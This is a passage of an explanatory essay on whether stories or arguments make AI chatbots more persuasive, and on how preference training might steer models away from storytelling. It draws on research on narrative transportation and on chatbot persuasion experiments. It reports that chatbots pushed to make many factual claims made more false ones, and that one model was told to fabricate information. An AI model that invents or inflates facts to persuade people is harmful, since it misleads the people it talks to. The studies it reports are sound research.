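# Stories versus arguments in AI persuasion, and what preference training suppresses

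## What stories, arguments and preference training are

Persuasion is the attempt to change what people believe or do through messages. Researchers commonly distinguish arguments, which give reasons and evidence, from stories. The distinction has become a question about artificial intelligence because large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write both on request, and because their developers adjust them using large collections of judgements about which of several answers is better. This process is called preference training. Some people who have read these collections think the judgements favour answers that don't tell stories. If they do, and if stories weaken people's urge to argue back, developers may be steering their models away from a strong form of influence that nobody has properly measured.

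### Story and argument

A story, or narrative, is an account of particular characters and of events that cause one another over time. It may be true or invented. In *Using narratives and storytelling to communicate science with nonexpert audiences*, Dahlstrom (2014) names causality, temporality and character as the three parts of "a fairly standard definition". The definition doesn't depend on subject or medium, so a news profile and a soap opera both qualify.

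Other scholars define a story more strictly. Freeman, Tanase and colleagues (2024), in *Can narrative help people engage with and understand information without being persuasive?*, cite a definition that requires a beginning, a middle and an end, with a conflict and its resolution. Researchers also disagree about whether emotional language is part of the definition or only a choice of style. Many don't define the terms at all. McDonald (2014), in *Narrative Research in Communication*, lists more than a dozen studies that only treat "story" and "narrative" as the same thing. His own minimum is one actor and one event in a causal frame of time and place, which is close to Dahlstrom's. Because definitions vary, two experiments on "stories" may have tested quite different texts.

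An argument is a message that supports a stated claim with reasons, facts or statistics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) calls the supporting parts premises and the claim they support the conclusion. True premises may guarantee the conclusion or only make it more likely, as in most arguments about policy.

Take a proposal to lower the speed limit on a town's residential streets from 30 to 20 miles an hour. An argument for it could run like this:

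> The council should lower the speed limit to 20 mph. A car at 20 stops in about half the distance it needs at 30, so a driver who sees a child step out is much more likely to stop in time. Driving half a mile would take only thirty seconds longer.

And here is an invented story for the same policy:

> Ruth was driving home along Mill Lane at 30, the speed limit. A boy ran out after his ball. She braked at once, but the car hit him two metres before it stopped. He was eight, and he spent that summer learning to walk again. Ruth drives the lane at 20 now, with a queue of cars behind her.

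The argument's claim is in its first sentence, and a reader can dispute each reason separately, by measuring stopping distances or by objecting that buses will run late. Ruth's story has no sentence about what the council should do, so the reader has to supply that claim. Dahlstrom says this is why stories need no justification, since "the story itself demonstrates the claim". Freeman and colleagues add that such a story shows what happened to one person without any claim about how typical the case is, which leaves a critic little to contradict. Researchers who credit stories with special power build on this. They argue that a reader absorbed in Ruth's drive, a state they call transportation, does less counterarguing, meaning that the reader raises fewer silent objections.

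Readers also reason in different directions with the two forms. They apply the argument's general fact about braking to Mill Lane, but generalise from the one street in Ruth's story to other streets. The sentence about stopping distances would keep its meaning in a leaflet or on a poster, while "the car stopped two metres too late" means little outside its story. Readers judge the argument by whether its figures are accurate, and the story by whether it is lifelike. Stories with opposite morals can both pass that test. An account of an ambulance stuck behind a line of cars driving at 20 could seem as true to life as Ruth's.

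Most real messages mix stories and arguments. According to the Living Handbook of Narratology's *Narratives in Rhetorical Discourse*, persuasive texts are rarely stories throughout, but they often use pieces of story to argue a point. Longer messages use testimonials, case studies and eyewitness accounts this way. An ordinary newspaper column might open with Ruth's drive and then give the stopping distances. Some argumentation theorists count storytelling itself as a way of arguing.

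Anyone comparing stories with arguments therefore has to decide how to separate them. Freeman and colleagues wrote up the same facts about a fictional drug twice, once as a bulleted list and once as a journalist's account of looking into the drug for a friend with the disease. That design isolates the form. The two messages about the speed limit would not, because their content also differs, with an injured child in one and a stopping distance in the other.

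Researchers usually get an AI to tell stories or make arguments by instructing it to. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had language models try to change people's minds about political issues under one of eight instructions. The "storytelling" instruction was to share personal experiences and build compelling narratives, and the "information" instruction was to present many facts and a lot of evidence. These labels describe the instructions, so a conversation labelled "storytelling" can still be full of statistics. A language model also has no personal life to draw on, so any "personal experience" it shares is borrowed or made up.

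### From a choice between two answers to a changed model

A language model first learns to predict text, then learns from examples to answer requests. Preference training comes next and adjusts the model to give more of the kinds of answers that people, or AI models standing in for them, have rated better. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

The process starts with a prompt, such as "Should my town lower its speed limit to 20?" The model writes two answers. Suppose answer A gives the argument above and answer B tells Ruth's story. A rater reads both and picks A. The prompt, the two answers and the choice form one record, and developers call a large collection of such records preference data. They collect choices because judging an answer is far easier than writing a good one, as Lambert explains in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF.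 The choice shows only that the rater preferred A to B, and both may be poor. Raters may be paid workers, ordinary users or AI models, and the mix behind the latest commercial systems is not public.

The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score r. A formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects scores to choices:

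P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

In the original version, each item has a positive strength, and its chance of winning is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. In *Lecture 2* of his course on the subject, Lambert derives the version above by writing each strength as exp(r), which lets the score r take any value, positive or negative. Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 2.5 and answer B a score of 1.5. The gap is 1 and exp(−1) is about 0.37, so the formula predicts that raters will choose A with probability 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 73% of the time. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Because only the gap matters, scores of 102.5 and 101.5 would also give 73%.

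Training penalizes the reward model for bad predictions. For each record, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. If the rater chose A, a prediction of 73% for A gives a penalty of 0.31. If the scores had been reversed, the prediction for A would have been 27% and the penalty 1.31. Training adjusts the model's parameters step by step to reduce the average penalty over the dataset.

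Preference training could steer a model away from stories in this way even if nobody wrote a rule against them. If answers like B keep losing to answers like A, lower scores for such answers fit the records better. A type of answer that wins 40 of every 100 comparisons against otherwise equal rivals ends up with a score about 0.4 lower. The score falls by the same amount whether raters dislike stories or have noticed that Ruth's story never quite answers the question. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, stresses how many things this single number combines, including honesty, tone, length, taste and the rater's own culture.

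In the last step the developer adjusts the original model. The model writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely in future. In the procedure of *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), an early paper from the AI company Anthropic, the score arrives once, at the end of the answer. A two-sentence story in the middle of a list of reasons therefore gets no score of its own. The same procedure subtracts something from the reward when the model drifts from its starting point:

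total reward = r − λ × (distance from the starting model)

The larger the constant λ, the closer the adjusted model stays to the old one. Developers usually go through the steps more than once. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they keep updating the preference data and the reward models. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and adjust the language model directly on the pairs.

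A preference dataset can only reveal preferences about features that vary within its pairs. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) call these features measurable preferences, and call the features that predict which answer wins expressed preferences. If both answers to every prompt were lists of reasons, the data couldn't show whether raters prefer stories. For each feature that varies, Movva and colleagues report a win-rate change, which is how many percentage points more or less often an answer wins when it has the feature, holding the difference in length between the answers constant. This is a correlation, but they point out that a model can still learn from it.

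### A chain of five claims

The worry that developers are steering models away from a powerful and unmeasured kind of influence depends on five claims:

1. Preference data penalize stories.
2. Training passes the penalty on to the model.
3. Stories are a strong form of influence that weakens resistance.
4. Existing tests of AI persuasion therefore miss something.
5. Story-based persuasion needs its own tests or its own rules.

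The claim that preference training suppresses storytelling can be wrong in three independent ways. The data may penalize something that merely resembles storytelling. One dataset study, for example, uses the label "narrative prose" for answers in paragraphs instead of lists, whether or not they contain a story. Other training data may also outweigh the penalty, so that it never affects the model. Or the penalty may change only the model's default behaviour, so that it tells fewer stories unprompted but tells them as well as ever when a user asks. Outsiders have trouble checking any of this. Lambert describes the path from data to behaviour as largely unaudited, since companies keep their training private.

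How strongly stories persuade is a separate question that only experiments on readers and listeners can settle, and findings about novelists may not apply to chatbots. Tests miss stories only where researchers let the model write as it usually does. Hackenburg and colleagues included a storytelling instruction, so anyone who says that existing tests have this gap has to specify which tests. If the gap is real, adding one condition to a standard test might be enough to close it. General rules against harmful manipulation, meaning influence that changes beliefs or behaviour in harmful ways, might also already cover stories.

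No single school of thought supports the whole chain of claims. Communication researchers who hold that stories lower resistance accept that stories are a strong form of influence. But they based that view on human storytelling, such as television drama and health campaigns, and it doesn't commit them to any claim about preference data or the effects of training.

Others, relying mostly on work by Hackenburg and colleagues, hold that AI persuades mainly through facts and arguments rather than stories. If they are right, a model that became less inclined to tell stories would lose little of its influence, and a test full of arguments would miss little of its persuasive ability. Their view doesn't depend on what raters prefer.

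The view that preference data penalize storytelling is based on studies of the data, such as that of Movva and colleagues. Its supporters usually infer that models inherit the penalty, because developers use these data to shape behaviour. The inference is reasonable, but it needs evidence from trained models. The view also does not imply that stories are especially persuasive, since raters could mark them down because they wanted a quick answer.

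The full worry therefore depends on both the claim about the data and the claim about the power of stories. Its conclusion could still be right if one of its premises were wrong. Someone who thinks that training leaves storytelling untouched may still want separate tests, because a questionnaire given right after a conversation would miss any effect that grows over the following weeks.

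## The view that stories persuade by lowering resistance

Most research on whether absorbed readers argue back less builds on *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (Green and Brock, 2000), which reports four experiments with American students. Green and Brock took the idea of transportation from the psychologist Richard Gerrig, who compared a reader to a traveller who loses sight of home and comes back "somewhat changed by the journey". They defined it as a melding of attention, imagery and feeling, and suggested three ways it might change beliefs. One was lower resistance, since transported readers might be less willing or able to dispute what the story implies. Readers might also respond to vividly pictured events as if they had lived through them, or grow fond of the characters and adopt their views.

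### A murder at the mall

For three of the experiments, Green and Brock used "Murder at the Mall", a nine-page story adapted from Sherwin Nuland's bestseller *How We Die*. A little girl, Katie, goes shopping with her college-age sister Joan, and a psychiatric patient stabs Katie to death. Nuland wanted to explain what happens in a dying body, so the text contains no argument about crime or mental illness.

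Readers then rated 15 statements from 1 to 7, which gave each reader a transportation score between 15 and 105. Eleven statements, such as "I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it", would suit any story. The other four were about how vividly the reader had pictured each character. To check that the score depended on the text, Green and Brock rewrote the story so that Katie gets the giggles watching a clown blow bubbles. The average score fell from 73.9 to 62.3.

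The students also answered questions about issues the story raises only indirectly. They estimated how often someone is stabbed to death in the United States and how likely a stabbing is at an Ohio mall. They said whether psychiatric patients should be allowed out unsupervised during the day, whether the world is just, and whether crime pays.

In the first experiment, with 97 students, Green and Brock compared readers above and below the median transportation score. The more transported readers thought violence more likely and wanted tighter restrictions on psychiatric patients. Both differences were about 0.4 standard deviations, though the one on patients narrowly missed statistical significance. Beliefs about justice didn't differ reliably. In the third experiment, with 274 students, beliefs differed clearly about violence and justice but not about psychiatric patients. When Green and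 Brock pooled the first three experiments, more transported readers held more "story-consistent" beliefs on every measure.

Some of these measures were rough. Answers to the two statements in the justice index were only weakly related (their reliability was 0.28, and researchers usually want at least 0.7). Green and Brock also counted agreement with "crime doesn't pay" as consistent with the story, because the murderer gained nothing, although they acknowledged that agreement normally indicates a belief in a just world, which they expected the story to weaken. Because the story states no claim, the researchers had to decide what it implied before they could say whether it had persuaded anyone.

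### Marking the false notes

Persuasion researchers often measure counterarguing by asking people to list the thoughts they had during a message, then sorting these into favourable and unfavourable. This method failed with Katie's story because readers wrote things like "Horrifying" or "The sister will be emotionally scarred for life", which neither support nor oppose any view about psychiatric patients.

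For the second experiment, with 69 students, Green and Brock therefore invented a task they named after Pinocchio. At the end of the session, readers went back through the story and circled "false notes", meaning anything that contradicted a fact or didn't make sense. The more transported half circled about 4 passages on average, compared with between 10 and 11 for the less transported half. People who generally enjoy thinking hard circled as many as people who don't. Green and Brock took this as a sign that transportation differs from careful thought about a message.

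The result is suggestive, but finding a false note in a story is different from arguing against its message. A reader could believe every detail of Katie's death and still think that malls are safe. Readers also circled the false notes after finishing the story, so those who had enjoyed it may have been more generous to it. Green and Brock noted that the sample was too small to test whether finding fewer false notes explained the difference in beliefs.

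### Attempts to control absorption

The comparisons so far were between readers who happened to be more or less transported. To find out whether transportation changes beliefs, researchers have to raise or lower it themselves, which proved difficult.

In the second experiment, some students read as if preparing to act the part of Joan, some simply paid attention, and some looked for words too hard for a fourth-grader. Their average transportation scores were 73.9, 70.7 and 65.0, respectively. The order was as expected, but the differences were not statistically significant, and several of the students looking for hard words said they had got caught up in the story and lost track of the task. The third experiment compared only the acting and attention instructions and found no difference. Green and Brock suspected that the story was too gripping for the instructions to matter, or that students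 had ignored them.

The fourth experiment used a new, less absorbing story and required students to confirm that they understood their instructions before they began. In the three-page story, "Two Were Left", a boy and his dog are stranded on the ice without food, and each resists the urge to kill the other until a pilot spots the glint of the boy's discarded knife. This time the word-hunters scored 59.0 for transportation and ordinary readers 63.8, a significant difference.

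Beliefs about loyalty and friendship differed too. On a scale from 1 to 7, students who had read an unrelated story or none averaged 4.50, those who hunted for hard words while reading the story averaged 4.65, and those who read it normally averaged 4.86. Hunting for hard words removed more than half of the story's effect. This is the article's best evidence that transportation causes belief change, because the researchers decided which students would be distracted.

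But the readers who were searching for words may also have understood less of the story. They got slightly more of the five recall questions wrong and mentioned fewer story elements when they listed their thoughts. The difference in beliefs was no longer significant when Green and Brock adjusted for recall (p = 0.10), but it remained significant when they adjusted for the listed thoughts (p = 0.04). They replied that neither measure of comprehension predicted beliefs, which is a fair answer, but five questions that nearly everyone gets right can't separate good readers from poor ones very well.

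Green and Brock report false notes only for the second experiment, where the instructions did not reliably change transportation (absorption in the story). None of the four experiments therefore shows that increasing absorption reduces objections and thereby changes beliefs.

### Fact and fiction

Green and Brock also varied what they told readers about the source. They presented "Murder at the Mall" as either a newspaper report or a short story from a fiction magazine, and in the third experiment they told some students it was a doctor's dream. The label did not affect transportation in any experiment and had little effect on beliefs.

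Fact and fiction had about the same effect even when nearly all readers remembered the label. In the fourth experiment, students had to circle "fiction" or "nonfiction" before they started, and all but 11 of 165 later remembered correctly. In the first and third experiments, about a third of readers couldn't say correctly afterwards whether the story was true, so they may not have noticed the label. Among readers in the earlier experiments who did remember it, the label sometimes made a difference, but not in a consistent direction. Invented violence had more influence in the first experiment, and supposedly factual violence had more on two measures in the second.

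Green and Brock concluded that stories might be useful to "speakers who lack cogent arguments" or credibility. Their conclusion is relevant to language models, whose personal anecdotes are always borrowed or made up. However, readers can't tell from a fiction label that a machine wrote the story.

### Three models of how stories work

Three models describe how a story might change a mind. In the transportation-imagery model, which Green and Brock published in 2002, a story first evokes mental images. A transported reader connects these images with the beliefs that the story implies, and the reader's beliefs shift. How far a reader is transported depends on the quality of the telling, the reader's imagination and the setting. Fewer objections may help, but the images are essential, so a story should persuade very few readers if they can't picture it.

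Slater and Rouner (2002), in *Entertainment-Education and Elaboration Likelihood*, began instead from a standard theory of how people process arguments. According to this theory, the elaboration likelihood model, people examine arguments carefully when they have a stake in the issue and are able to think about it. Otherwise they rely on cues such as whether the speaker is an expert. Slater and Rouner were interested in soap operas and similar programmes with an educational message, whose viewers may have no stake in the issue at all. Their extended model replaces the personal stake with involvement in the story:

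1. A good plot, skilful production and an unobtrusive message draw viewers in.
2. Viewers become absorbed and identify with the characters.
3. While they follow the plot they do little counterarguing, even against ideas they would normally reject.
4. Their attitudes move towards those that the story implies.

Involvement therefore has opposite effects in the two versions. People with a stake in an issue examine an argument more closely, but viewers involved in a story examine its message less closely.

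Moyer-Gusé's entertainment overcoming resistance model of 2008 keeps this idea but treats counterarguing as one of several kinds of resistance, each of which a different feature of the story can weaken. Ruth's story could meet all of them:

| Form of resistance | How a driver might resist Ruth's story | What weakens it in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Reactance (anger at feeling pushed) | "Nobody tells me how to drive." | The story form makes the wish to persuade less obvious, and a character who feels like a friend seems less bossy |
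| Counterarguing | "His parents should have been watching him." | Absorption in the plot and identification with Ruth |
| Selective avoidance | The driver skips anything about road safety | Enjoyment of the story |
| Perceived invulnerability | "I would have stopped in time." | Similarity to Ruth and identification with her |

These differences affect what would count as evidence against each model. If a story changed beliefs while readers argued back as much as ever, that would count against Slater and Rouner's model, because counterarguing is its main link between absorption and attitudes. Moyer-Gusé could answer that the story had reduced reactance or made readers feel vulnerable, and Green and Brock could attribute the change to the mental images it evoked. Their models are therefore harder to refute, and testing either one requires measuring more than counterarguing.

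### The pooled evidence

*The Extended Transportation-Imagery Model* (van Laer, de Ruyter and colleagues, 2014) combined 132 effect sizes from 76 articles, some of them unpublished. Readers who were more transported by a story had fewer critical thoughts (a correlation of −0.20) and held more story-consistent beliefs (0.26), intentions (0.31) and attitudes (0.44). Transportation correlated most strongly with emotional responses (0.57).

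These figures are higher than the correlations in the original studies because van Laer and colleagues corrected them for imprecise measurement. The correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the two measures' reliabilities:

ρ = r_xy / √(r_xx × r_yy)

If both scales had a reliability of 0.8, for example, an observed correlation of 0.16 would become 0.20.

The pattern only partly supports the view that stories work by lowering resistance. Transportation correlates with fewer critical thoughts, but it correlates much more strongly with feelings. This is partly because the measure of transportation includes feelings: one statement on Green and Brock's scale is "The narrative affected me emotionally". Van Laer and colleagues had too few studies to test whether the drop in critical thoughts explains the change in attitudes. They suggested that readers with a personal interest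 in a story's subject may keep judging the story critically while absorbed in it.

They also found that the average effect across all outcomes was 0.34 in studies that used Green and Brock's scale and 0.56 in studies that used other scales. In most of the studies with other scales, participants first answered questions about positive feelings, which may have put them in a good mood for the questions that followed.

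Ratcliff and Sun (2020), in *Overcoming resistance through narratives*, pooled 15 effect sizes from nine experiments that compared resistance to stories with resistance to other kinds of message. Stories met with less resistance, by 0.21 standard deviations, so the average reader of a story showed less resistance than about 58% of the people who received another kind of message. They also pooled 63 effect sizes from 25 studies of how engagement with a story relates to resistance. The correlation was −0.13, so engagement accounts for less than 2% of the variation in resistance. The correlation also varied with the story's genre, length and medium.

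Both averages are small but in the direction the theory predicts. The comparison with other messages is the stronger evidence because it comes from experiments, but nine experiments are few for a claim about stories in general.

### One story, three audiences

An average can also hide stories that provoke resistance. For *Evidence of Heterogeneity in the Direction and Magnitude of Narrative Effects*, Xu, Winett and Niederdeppe (2021) tested two messages on three groups of Americans. One was a story about Alisha and Jason, working parents in Denver who can't find affordable childcare. The other argued for the same childcare policies without characters or a plot. Each participant read one message, chosen at random, then rated their transportation and counterarguing from 1 to 7.

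| Participants | Counterarguing (story / other message) | Transportation (story / other message) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,747 members of the public | 3.05 / 2.83 | 5.07 / 5.21 |
| 297 state legislators | 3.45 / 2.93 | 4.81 / 4.82 |
| 500 users of an online survey site | 2.63 / 2.73 (no significant difference) | 5.30 / 4.95 |

Among the public and the legislators, the story caused more counterarguing. Only the online volunteers, who most resemble the usual participants in such research, found it more transporting. Xu and colleagues warned that studies of easily recruited volunteers may have made the theory look more reliable than it is. They couldn't rule out that timing explained the difference, since the volunteers took part in May 2020, when the pandemic had closed many childcare centres.

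The effects on policy views are even harder to fit to the theory. Among members of the public who had opposed the policies, the story raised support more than the other message did, although it had produced more counterarguing in the public sample as a whole. It must have worked in some way other than by reducing counterarguing. Among legislators, the story backfired, apparently because of Republicans who already opposed the policies, and counterarguing probably played a part.

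A supporter of Slater and Rouner's model could reply that this story was hardly unobtrusive. It described the policies that would help Alisha and Jason, so readers could easily see what it was meant to persuade them of. That reply would defend the model but narrow its scope. The model would not cover a chatbot that tells Ruth's story to someone who has just asked about speed limits, because telling it there isn't unobtrusive either.

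### Readers who differ from the start

Most of the studies behind the pooled correlations measured transportation but did not vary it experimentally, so the more absorbed readers may have differed from the others before they read the story. For *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds* (2004), Green had 152 students read a story about a gay man at his college fraternity's reunion. Readers who knew more about its themes or found it more realistic were more transported. A student with a gay friend might be more absorbed in the story and agree with it more, without the absorption causing the agreement.

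The meta-analysis by van Laer and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Transportation correlated at 0.30 with a general tendency to get lost in stories and at 0.21 with familiarity with the topic or genre. Both correlations are at least as strong as the one between transportation and critical thoughts.

Green and Brock partly addressed this problem in an additional study, which recorded 50 students' beliefs five to nine weeks before they read about Katie. Earlier beliefs didn't predict who would be transported, and transported readers changed their views on psychiatric patients and justice more than other readers did. This makes it less likely that the story merely appealed to people who already agreed with it. But a study of 50 people can easily miss a modest relationship, and this one checked only prior beliefs, not knowledge or temperament.

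### What counterarguing scales capture

Most recent studies have replaced thought-listing with scales on which people rate how much they argued with the message. These scales are quick and give consistent answers, but people may partly be reporting that they disagree. In the three samples of Xu and colleagues, self-reported counterarguing correlated with support for the policies at −0.66, −0.88 and −0.72. At −0.88, a researcher who already knows a legislator's view of the policy learns little more from his rating of how much he argued back. Someone persuaded by a story may also remember objecting less than he did, in which case persuasion would have lowered the counterarguing score rather than resulted from less counterarguing.

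Researchers usually ask about transportation and counterarguing in the same set of questions after the message. Xu and colleagues point out that neither their own data nor most published studies can show which came first. People may become absorbed in a story because they find little in it to object to.

Bodily measures such as heart rate or brain activity might avoid some of these problems, but Green and Appel (2024), in *Narrative Transportation*, advise caution in interpreting them. The same brain region is involved in many mental processes, so activity there doesn't prove that a person is absorbed.

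Green and Appel have also revised the theory. In 2000 Green and Brock suggested that transported readers lose access to some of what they know about the real world, which would explain why they don't use that knowledge to object to the story. Later researchers tracked people's attention during stories and found that it rises and falls. People who were more transported thought more about themselves and the real world. Green and Appel now think that a story often brings up readers' own memories, and that memories that fit the story strengthen its message. If the memories contradict the story, readers may become critical and stop being absorbed.

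This is more plausible than the idea of a reader cut off from reality, and it suggests that the effect of Ruth's story may depend on the driver's experience. Drivers who have had a near miss may find it convincing, while those who have driven the same lane at 30 for twenty years without incident may start to argue against it early on.

### Objections that come later

Even a clear drop in counterarguing during reading wouldn't show that the new belief lasts. A driver who raised no objection to Ruth's story can still hear one the next day from a neighbour who waited for an ambulance. Green and Brock asked about beliefs in the same session as the story and never showed readers an opposing message, so they acknowledged having no evidence on whether the beliefs would last. They still predicted that beliefs formed through stories would last longer than beliefs formed through arguments, because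 stories combine feeling with thought and are easy to remember. They didn't predict that stories would have a stronger immediate effect, and thought arguments might even have the advantage there.

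## The view that AI persuades mainly through facts and arguments

Experiments with chatbots so far fit Green and Brock's guess that arguments may have the advantage in the short run. People change their minds more when researchers tell a chatbot to give facts than when they tell it to use stories. Forbidding the chatbot to use facts usually makes it less persuasive. Supporters of this view explain that a language model can recall something relevant on almost any subject and write it out within a second, which no human speaker can do. Their claim is only about conversations with machines, so novels and soap operas could still change beliefs.

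### Eight instructions

The main evidence comes from three experiments in which Hackenburg and colleagues gave chatbots one of eight instructions. They collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 British adults, many of whom took part more than once. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models, and rated it again immediately afterwards. The models argued for 707 positions on subjects from housing to national security. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

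The model received a randomly chosen instruction, so differences in results between the instructions can't come from differences between the people. The basic instruction only told the model to be as persuasive as possible. The table compares the other instructions with the basic one and gives the average number of fact-checkable claims the models made in each of four sets of conversations.

| Instruction | What the model had to do | Effect compared with basic (points) | Claims per conversation (lowest and highest set) |
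|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Present many facts and a lot of evidence | +2.29 | 8.0 to 21.8 |
| Mixed | Choose freely among all the methods | +1.37 | 3.4 to 12.4 |
| Debate | Use techniques from debates in the UK Parliament | +1.26 | 3.9 to 12.8 |
| Norms | Show that other people agree | +0.04 | 3.3 to 12.0 |
| Basic | Be as persuasive as possible | 0 | 1.6 to 4.3 |
| Storytelling | Share personal experiences and build narratives | −0.02 | 2.2 to 6.9 |
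| Moral reframing | Tie the position to the listener's values | −0.78 | 1.0 to 2.2 |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out the listener's views before arguing | −1.53 | 0.9 to 2.5 |

Compared with the control group, the basic instruction moved people by 8.34 points and the information instruction by 10.60, which is 27% more. The storytelling estimate, measured relative to the basic instruction, has a standard error of 0.23 and a 95% interval from about −0.5 to +0.4, which rules out any large average benefit. Models instructed to tell stories still moved people by about 8 points, about as much as when they chose their own method.

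The results vary around this average. Storytelling did 0.75 points better than the basic instruction in the set of conversations where GPT-4o was the only model, and 0.80 points worse in the last set, which used the newest models. Neither difference is statistically significant, but the four estimates vary slightly more than chance would usually produce, so storytelling may suit some models better than others.

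### Counting claims

Hackenburg and colleagues explain the pattern by information density, the number of fact-checkable claims the AI makes in a conversation. They used GPT-4o to extract the claims, 466,769 in total, and had two professional fact-checkers count the claims in 198 of the messages. The two counts were strongly correlated (0.87). "A car at 20 stops in about half the distance it needs at 30" would count as a claim, but "a child's safety matters more than a driver's convenience" would not, although both are reasons for lowering the speed limit. Information density therefore misses any argument that rests on values or logic alone.

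Instructions that produced more claims tended to be more persuasive, by 0.30 points per extra claim. The correlation was 0.76, but with only eight instructions its 95% interval runs from 0.05 to 0.99, so the relationship could be weak or nearly perfect. Across all experimental conditions, including different models and kinds of training, information density explains an estimated 44% of the variation in persuasive effect, and 75% among models that companies had already trained for release.

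The 0.30 figure is an average, and it fits some comparisons badly. In the last set, the information instruction produced about 17 more claims per conversation than the basic one. At 0.30 points each, those claims should have added about 5 points, but the actual gain was 2.8. Hackenburg and colleagues also report that the norms instruction in that set produced nearly three times as many claims as the basic one, yet persuaded people slightly less. Many of those claims were presumably about how many other people agree, so the content of claims seems to matter as well as their number.

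Models instructed to use deep canvassing made at most two or three claims per conversation and still moved people by nearly 7 points. At 0.30 points each, the claims would explain less than one of those points. The experiments are therefore good evidence that more facts make a chatbot more persuasive, but weaker evidence that facts account for most of its persuasiveness.

Training for persuasion also increased the number of claims. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the listener's view. At each turn a language model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the participant saw the one the reward model scored highest. With two of Meta's Llama models, this raised persuasion by 2.32 points and added 1.15 claims per conversation. The added claims can again explain only part of the gain, since 1.15 claims at 0.30 points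 each come to about a third of a point. The reward model also compared only replies to the same instruction, so it never compared a reply from a model told to tell stories with one from a model told to give facts.

### More claims, more errors

A second AI model, with access to web search, rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not. But the information instruction, which made models most persuasive, also made the best persuaders less accurate. Under that instruction, 62% of the claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. For GPT-4.5, the figures in one experiment were 56% and 70%.

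False claims could themselves drive persuasion, since a speaker who may invent facts can always find a convenient one. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by telling one model to use fabricated information. Its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it became no more persuasive. They also found no sign that inaccurate claims helped once they controlled for the total number of claims. Errors therefore look like a by-product of making more claims. The instruction to fabricate raised inaccuracy only slightly, though, so it was not a strong test.

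In the conditions expected to be most persuasive, the models made about 22 claims per conversation, and nearly 30% of these were inaccurate. Few participants could have checked them all during a short chat. So even if facts are what persuades, people may be responding to how well supported a message looks, whether or not its claims are accurate.

### Taking the facts away

Another way to find out whether facts matter is to remove them, as *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) did with people who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants described the theory and their reasons for believing it, and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. GPT-4 then tried to talk them out of it. In the standard version, average confidence fell from 80.5 to 69.6.

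They then changed one feature at a time, with 1,290 participants across all versions. Some participants learned beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds. Others thought they were in a debate, or talked to an AI instructed to inform rather than persuade them. None of these changes made a detectable difference. In the "No Facts" version, the AI still told people that the theory was false but had to persuade them without evidence, counterarguments or reasoning. Their confidence in the theory fell by only 3.8 points, about 7 points less than in the standard version.

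Costello and colleagues had another model rate the AI's first message in each conversation for 16 persuasion strategies, which they combined into five groups. Without facts, the AI used stories, metaphors and examples much more, by 1.83 standard deviations, but this didn't make up for the missing evidence. Messages with more facts and reasoned rebuttal were associated with larger drops in belief, by 4.85 points per standard deviation, as were messages that cited more sources and experts. For stories, metaphors and examples, the estimate was −1.09, which can't be distinguished from zero.

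This result is harder for supporters of stories to dismiss than a null result for a storytelling instruction, because the AI did switch to story-like material. But the rating groups anecdotes about one person with analogies. Costello and colleagues also acknowledge that their "No Facts" instruction removed several things at once, including sources and precise detail. They didn't randomly assign stories to conversations that kept their facts, so they can't say whether a story would have made the evidence more persuasive.

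The subject may also favour facts. Whether a government staged the moon landing is a factual question, and believers have usually offered evidence that an opponent can rebut. But whether to lower the speed limit on Mill Lane depends partly on how much a delay matters compared with a child's safety, which data on stopping distances cannot settle.

In one version, the AI had to keep its replies short. It wrote about half as many words and made about a third fewer claims (17.7 per conversation, compared with 26.2), yet belief fell at least as much as in the standard version. Costello and colleagues suggest that the right counterevidence may matter more than the amount. That is plausible, but the result is also consistent with the estimate of 0.30 points per claim. By that estimate, making fewer claims would have reduced the persuasive effect by about 2.6 points, and the experiment could reliably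 detect only differences of 6 or 7 points.

### Captains and gardeners

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues compared chatbots that campaigned with and without facts for candidates in the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. Costello and colleagues describe the loss of persuasiveness without facts as dramatic in both countries, but the results for voting intentions were less uniform. When a chatbot campaigned for the Canadian Conservative Pierre Poilievre, the share of people who said they would vote for him rose by 7.2 percentage points with facts and by 2.5 without. The two versions did not differ reliably for his opponent, Mark Carney, or for either candidate in Poland.

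Lin and colleagues had two language models rate how much each conversation used 27 persuasion strategies. The chatbots told not to use facts gave less evidence, as intended. They also did less to make voters think critically and to answer objections in advance, so the instruction removed much of the argument along with the facts.

It didn't replace the facts with stories in any strict sense. One of the chatbots without facts compared Carney to a seasoned captain steering a ship through turbulent waters, and to a gardener keeping the economy healthy. These are metaphors, in which nothing happens to any particular person. The instructions had asked for analogies and metaphors and had told the chatbot to "keep it general". That rules out most good stories, because they depend on details, such as the ball and the two metres in Ruth's story. The comparison therefore tested facts against vague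 praise, and a chatbot that told voters about one family's struggle with rent might have done better.

Another comparison in Poland comes slightly closer to a test of stories. Some chatbots received a plainer instruction that didn't recommend any method. They used much the same strategies as the standard version apart from storytelling, which the standard instruction had encouraged. The two versions did not differ reliably in their effects on voting intentions. But the plainer version's effect on people's stated likelihood of voting was about 6 points lower than the standard version's among supporters of Rafał Trzaskowski, and about 6 points higher among supporters of Karol Nawrocki. It's hard to see how storytelling could explain both differences.

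### Against champion debaters

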